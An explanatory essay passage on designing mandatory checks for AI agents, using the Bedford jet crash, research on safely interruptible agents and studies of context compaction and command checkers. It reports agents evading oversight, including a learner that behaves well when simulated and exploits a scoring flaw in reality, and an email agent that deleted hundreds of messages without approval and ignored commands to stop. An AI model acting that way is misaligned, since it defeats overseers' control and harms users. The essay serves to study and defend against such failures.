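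This works only if both policies pass the gate equally often. Suppose an AI agent can submit ten changes to a program separately or all together. Submitting them together saves 9k, so training favours large submissions, which are harder to inspect. The agent may also find an ungated way to do the same thing. Designers therefore need to gate every way of performing the action and make the cost depend as little as possible on how the agent divides its work.

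Even when a check is mandatory, the reviewer still chooses how much effort to put into it. In the first worked example, a check costs 1. Suppose 0.2 of that is for opening a report and pressing "approve", and 0.8 is for reading it. The gate can force the reviewer to press the button but not to read. Reading saves 200 times the base rate on average, so it is worthwhile only if the base rate is above 0.4%. At 0.1%, the reviewer does better by approving everything unread. The average cost per case is then 0.46, compared with 0.26 with no check, and just as many faults escape.

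A program can't put less effort into a fixed test, but a person can, so an organisation can ask human checkers for evidence that only doing the check would produce. The Bedford jet's recorder registered how far the control surfaces moved, so a gate could in principle have required full movement in each direction instead of a tick on a list. At many airlines, one pilot reads out each checklist item, both verify it, and the other answers aloud. This makes it harder for one pilot to skip an item unnoticed, but it does little if both have come to see the check as pointless.

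### Learning rules that ignore forced steps

An agent may learn to avoid situations where someone forces it to do something. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that learns from rewards. It earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to switch the robot off and carry it in, so it earns nothing. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of the task, going outside is worth about 0.5 on average, so it learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

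Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it ends up acting as though nobody will interrupt it again, however often people have done so. Whether an agent qualifies depends on how it learns. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of each action in each situation. After every step, it moves its estimate towards

reward + γ × value of the best next action,

where γ is the weight it gives to the future. It uses the best next action even if a person then forces a different one, so interruptions don't distort its estimates in the long run. Q-learning therefore qualifies.

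Sarsa, a similar method, updates its value estimates using the next action actually taken. If that action is forced and has a low value, Sarsa lowers its estimate for the previous step and learns to avoid the situation. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by replacing the forced action in the update formula with one drawn from Sarsa's own policy. They also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, so even a very capable learner need not resist interruption.

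These proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, which it can't do if someone always forces the same step. One schedule that satisfies the proof for Q-learning lets the agent choose its own action 10% of the time after 100 visits to a situation and 1% of the time after 10,000. That is unacceptable for a check that must never be skipped, unless the agent explores in a simulation where missed faults do no harm.

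An agent that acts as though nobody will force it to check has no incentive to evade the gate, but it has not necessarily learned to check. It will still try to skip the check whenever skipping earns more reward, so the gate has to stay in place after training.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested several learning methods under supervision. The agent could do a task in a simulation or in reality, and in both it could earn an extra point by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. If it chose reality, a supervisor first simulated its behaviour and aborted the task if it exploited the flaw there. The outcome was the same in each of 100 training runs:

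| Learning method | What the agent learned to do |
|---|---|
| Q-learning and the corrected Sarsa | Try to exploit the flaw in reality, where the supervisor stops it |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Choose the simulation and exploit the flaw there, without supervision |
| Evolution strategy | Behave well when simulated, then exploit the flaw in reality |

An evolution strategy tries out whole policies and keeps those that earn the most. Here it earned more than the other methods and was the most dangerous, because passing the check gave no information about what it would do next. Langlois and Everitt prove that any method that directly maximises total reward has an incentive to get around oversight in this way. Developers first train language models to predict text, then train them with rewards, mostly by searching directly for policies that earn more. Orseau and Armstrong left this family of methods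 as an open question, so it would be unsafe to assume that AI agents built on these models ignore forced steps.

Ignoring forced steps also has a drawback. In another test, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. The agents that left their off switch alone also drank the whisky, because their training methods did not account for its effect on their later actions either.

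### Keeping the rule where the agent cannot edit it

An AI agent can lose its instructions during a long session. When the session's text nears the limit of what the model can take in, the software replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid six times as often as descriptions of what to build. But compaction barely changed the benchmark scores of models with the largest limits, so a developer who looks only at scores would not notice that a required check had gone.

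In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete but to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and "it lost my original instruction", she wrote in a post that the programmer Simon Willison quoted. According to the OECD incident report *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), the agent deleted hundreds of emails and ignored her commands to stop, so she had to intervene physically. If the email system had required her confirmation before each deletion, compaction could not have removed that check.

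*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) offers a tool that extracts the user's constraints and keeps them separate from the summary. This preserves the instruction, but it is only a partial remedy because coding agents often ignore some of the instructions they have.

Freezing the model does not protect a rule either. The coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested kept the same model, but its memory of ordinary work raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.6% to 20.6%, so designers also have to control what enters the memory. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes a system with a frozen model and a verifier that evaluates each proposed lesson. But a verifier that judged lessons only by task results might approve "skip the tests" if the tests rarely found anything. A rule about checking is safest where the agent cannot write and where only someone who gains nothing from skipping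 the check can change it.

### What a program can check before an AI agent acts

A program can easily catch some of an AI agent's mistakes just before they take effect. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) built a checker for typed computer commands and tested it on 9,930 commands for 482 software tools. A fifth were valid. The rest contained equal numbers of four kinds of error: a program that didn't exist, broken syntax, an invalid long option or an invalid short option.

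| What the program checks | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and program name | 50% | 0% |
| Syntax, program name and options | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| The same, but ignoring ambiguous options | 95.8% | 7.0% |

A check typically takes 2.55 milliseconds. The simplest version catches every error of two kinds and none of the other two, so the 50% in the first row depends on how many errors of each kind the test included. Real mistakes may be distributed quite differently. Althoubi tried only 42 commands written by an AI model, and all of them were valid, so the detection rate for real mistakes is unknown.

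False alarms become a bigger problem as errors become rarer. If 1% of an agent's commands are invalid, the version in the last row produces about seven false alarms for every error it catches. Althoubi suggests blocking only commands that fail the exact tests of syntax and program name, and warning about doubtful options. This avoids most needless blocks, but an agent that sees seven false warnings for every true one may learn to ignore them.

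How an agent expresses an action can matter more than the checker. An instruction to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file goes wrong if someone has since added a line above them. In Althoubi's tests, line-number edits silently corrupted 99.1% of files after a one-line shift. If the agent instead quotes the code it wants to replace, a program can reject the edit when the quotation no longer matches. Althoubi's strictest guard let through one silent error in 8,320 trials. But it applied only 51% of single edits to files that had changed, compared with 98% for a looser method, so the agent would have to redo many edits.

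These checks show whether a command or edit will work as written, not whether it is a good idea, so a valid command can still delete the wrong emails. Althoubi also assumes that the agent makes honest mistakes and isn't trying to get past the checker.

A program can settle only rules that leave nothing to interpretation. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can compare the dates, but someone has to judge whether a conflict is material. If the firm leaves that judgment to a program, it may certify disclosures that nobody has assessed. Using an AI judge to compare the dates merely wastes money.

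Rhodes had four AI models sort 832 conditions like these into those that code can settle and those that need judgement. Their classifications matched almost perfectly on obvious cases but often differed on regulations. On the rules for a working credit agent, the models tended to make the same mistakes. All four classified 41 of the 73 conditions as ones that code can settle, but seven of those needed judgement.

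Under one of its rules, the credit agent may record a customer's consent only if the customer has explicitly given it. The agent fills in that record itself, so a program that looks up the record can find only what the agent claimed. Rhodes therefore accepts a coded check only if it reads records the agent cannot write, responds when the facts change, and gives the same answer when only the wording changes. A judge handles everything else. This reduced the mistaken acceptances from seven to three, but it also reduced the total accepted from 41 to 20, so the share of mistakes hardly fell.

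Until such tests improve, people should decide in advance which rules code should enforce, at least where mistakes would do serious harm. The remaining rules need a judge, and although a gate can require the judge to give a verdict, it can't ensure that the judge thinks about it.

### An interlock that nobody had tested

The Gulfstream jet that crashed at Bedford had a gate, the interlock between its gust lock and its throttles. Gulfstream intended the interlock to stop the throttles at about 6 degrees while the lock was on, which would have kept the jet from gaining significant speed. In tests on nine other jets of the same model after the accident, the throttles could move three to four times that far.

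At Bedford, the throttles hit the interlock, and the engines fell short of normal takeoff power. The captain then switched on the autothrottle, which moved the throttles slightly further, and the jet kept accelerating. The NTSB calculated that without the autothrottle, the jet would still have reached takeoff speed, about seven seconds later and 1,200 feet further down the runway.

Gulfstream pointed to two other protections. The locked controls would be obvious to any pilot who did the control check, and the gust lock had a red handle next to the wing flap lever. But this crew had skipped the check, and red is harder to notice at night. Only the interlock was supposed to work regardless of what the crew did, and nobody had tested whether it would. The FAA had approved it after a review of three engineering drawings, although Gulfstream had changed the design from earlier models.

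A broken gate can go unnoticed for years because it leaves the same record as a working one until someone tries to do what it should prevent. Normal takeoffs don't test the interlock because the gust lock is off. Pushing the throttles forward on a parked jet with the lock on would have exposed the fault at once. Software teams can test a gate the same way, by submitting a change that should fail and seeing whether the gate blocks it. They should repeat the test whenever the gate or the system around it changes.

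In 2017, the FAA ordered owners to refit the interlock and add a test of it to their maintenance programmes. It estimated that the work would cost $18,345 for each of 425 US aircraft, or about $7.8 million in total (Federal Register, 2017). At the earlier example's $100 million per crash, the refit pays for itself if it has an 8% chance of preventing one.

Under the order, operators carry out the test, but they cannot replace it or change how often they do it without the FAA's approval. A run of clean results therefore doesn't entitle an operator to stop testing.

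### The case against mandatory checks

A mandatory check wastes effort when faults really are rare, as in the first worked example, where the base rate is 0.1%. Selective verification can do better if the agent can tell risky cases from safe ones.

Checks also add delay, some far more than others. If an AI agent runs 200 commands, Althoubi's checker adds about half a second in total. A person who takes a minute to approve each command adds more than three hours, and is likely to start approving commands without reading them.

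People also find ways around gates. The procedure in the Gulfstream manual was to release the gust lock before starting the engines. According to the NTSB, some pilots who forgot would use a hydraulic shutoff valve to free the lock afterwards, to avoid shutting the engines down. This worked on the ground at low speed and seemed harmless. One of the Bedford pilots probably tried it at about 150 knots, when the force of the air on the elevator made the lock too hard to release. The NTSB thinks this attempt contributed to the crew's delay in stopping, and so helped to turn a recoverable mistake into a fatal one.

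Removing a gate after training creates a different risk. Langlois and Everitt give the example of a supervisor who stops a self-driving car from leaving the road during training but isn't there when the car goes into use. If the car has learned to rely on those interventions, its clean training record will be misleading.

### When to retire a check

An organisation needs some way to end checks that are no longer worthwhile, but the checker's own clean record is weak evidence, even if the check took place every time. The checker may have stopped looking, the check may be broken, or the check may be deterring the faults it no longer finds. A safer rule is to retire a mandatory check only if all of these conditions hold:

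- Independent auditors have examined a random sample of work done without the check and found few enough faults to be confident that the base rate is below break-even.
- Planted faults have shown how many real ones the auditors would probably miss.
- The break-even rate counts the whole loss, including the part that falls on other people.
- Someone who doesn't benefit from skipping the check has approved the change.

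The auditors need to see work done without the check because p may depend on whether the check is in place. An organisation could lift the check for a randomly chosen group, tell that group, and have auditors inspect the group's work before any faults do harm. If the check had been deterring faults, the trial should reveal that.

In the first worked example, the break-even rate is 0.5%. By the rule of three, auditors who find 80% of faults would need about 750 clean audits to show that the fault rate is below this. An agent that bore only a tenth of the loss would calculate a break-even rate of 5% and need only about 75.

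A second AI model may not be independent enough to be the auditor. Rhodes tried accepting coded checks when they agreed with an AI judge. Checks that agreed with the judge more often in a first set of cases also did so in later ones, but the share of rules that code could really settle did not rise steadily. The judge seemed to miss the same things as the models it judged. Better evidence would come from people, exact tests, or results such as customer claims.

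Once a check has met these conditions, random audits should replace it so that some checking continues. The full check should return if an audit finds a fault or the producer changes.

Nobody can collect enough evidence to justify dropping checks for the rarest and most harmful faults. For the flight control check, it would take 30 million clean takeoffs, roughly 200 times as many as the NBAA analysed. Pilots should therefore keep making the check unless engineers remove the hazards it guards against and confirm by testing that they are gone.
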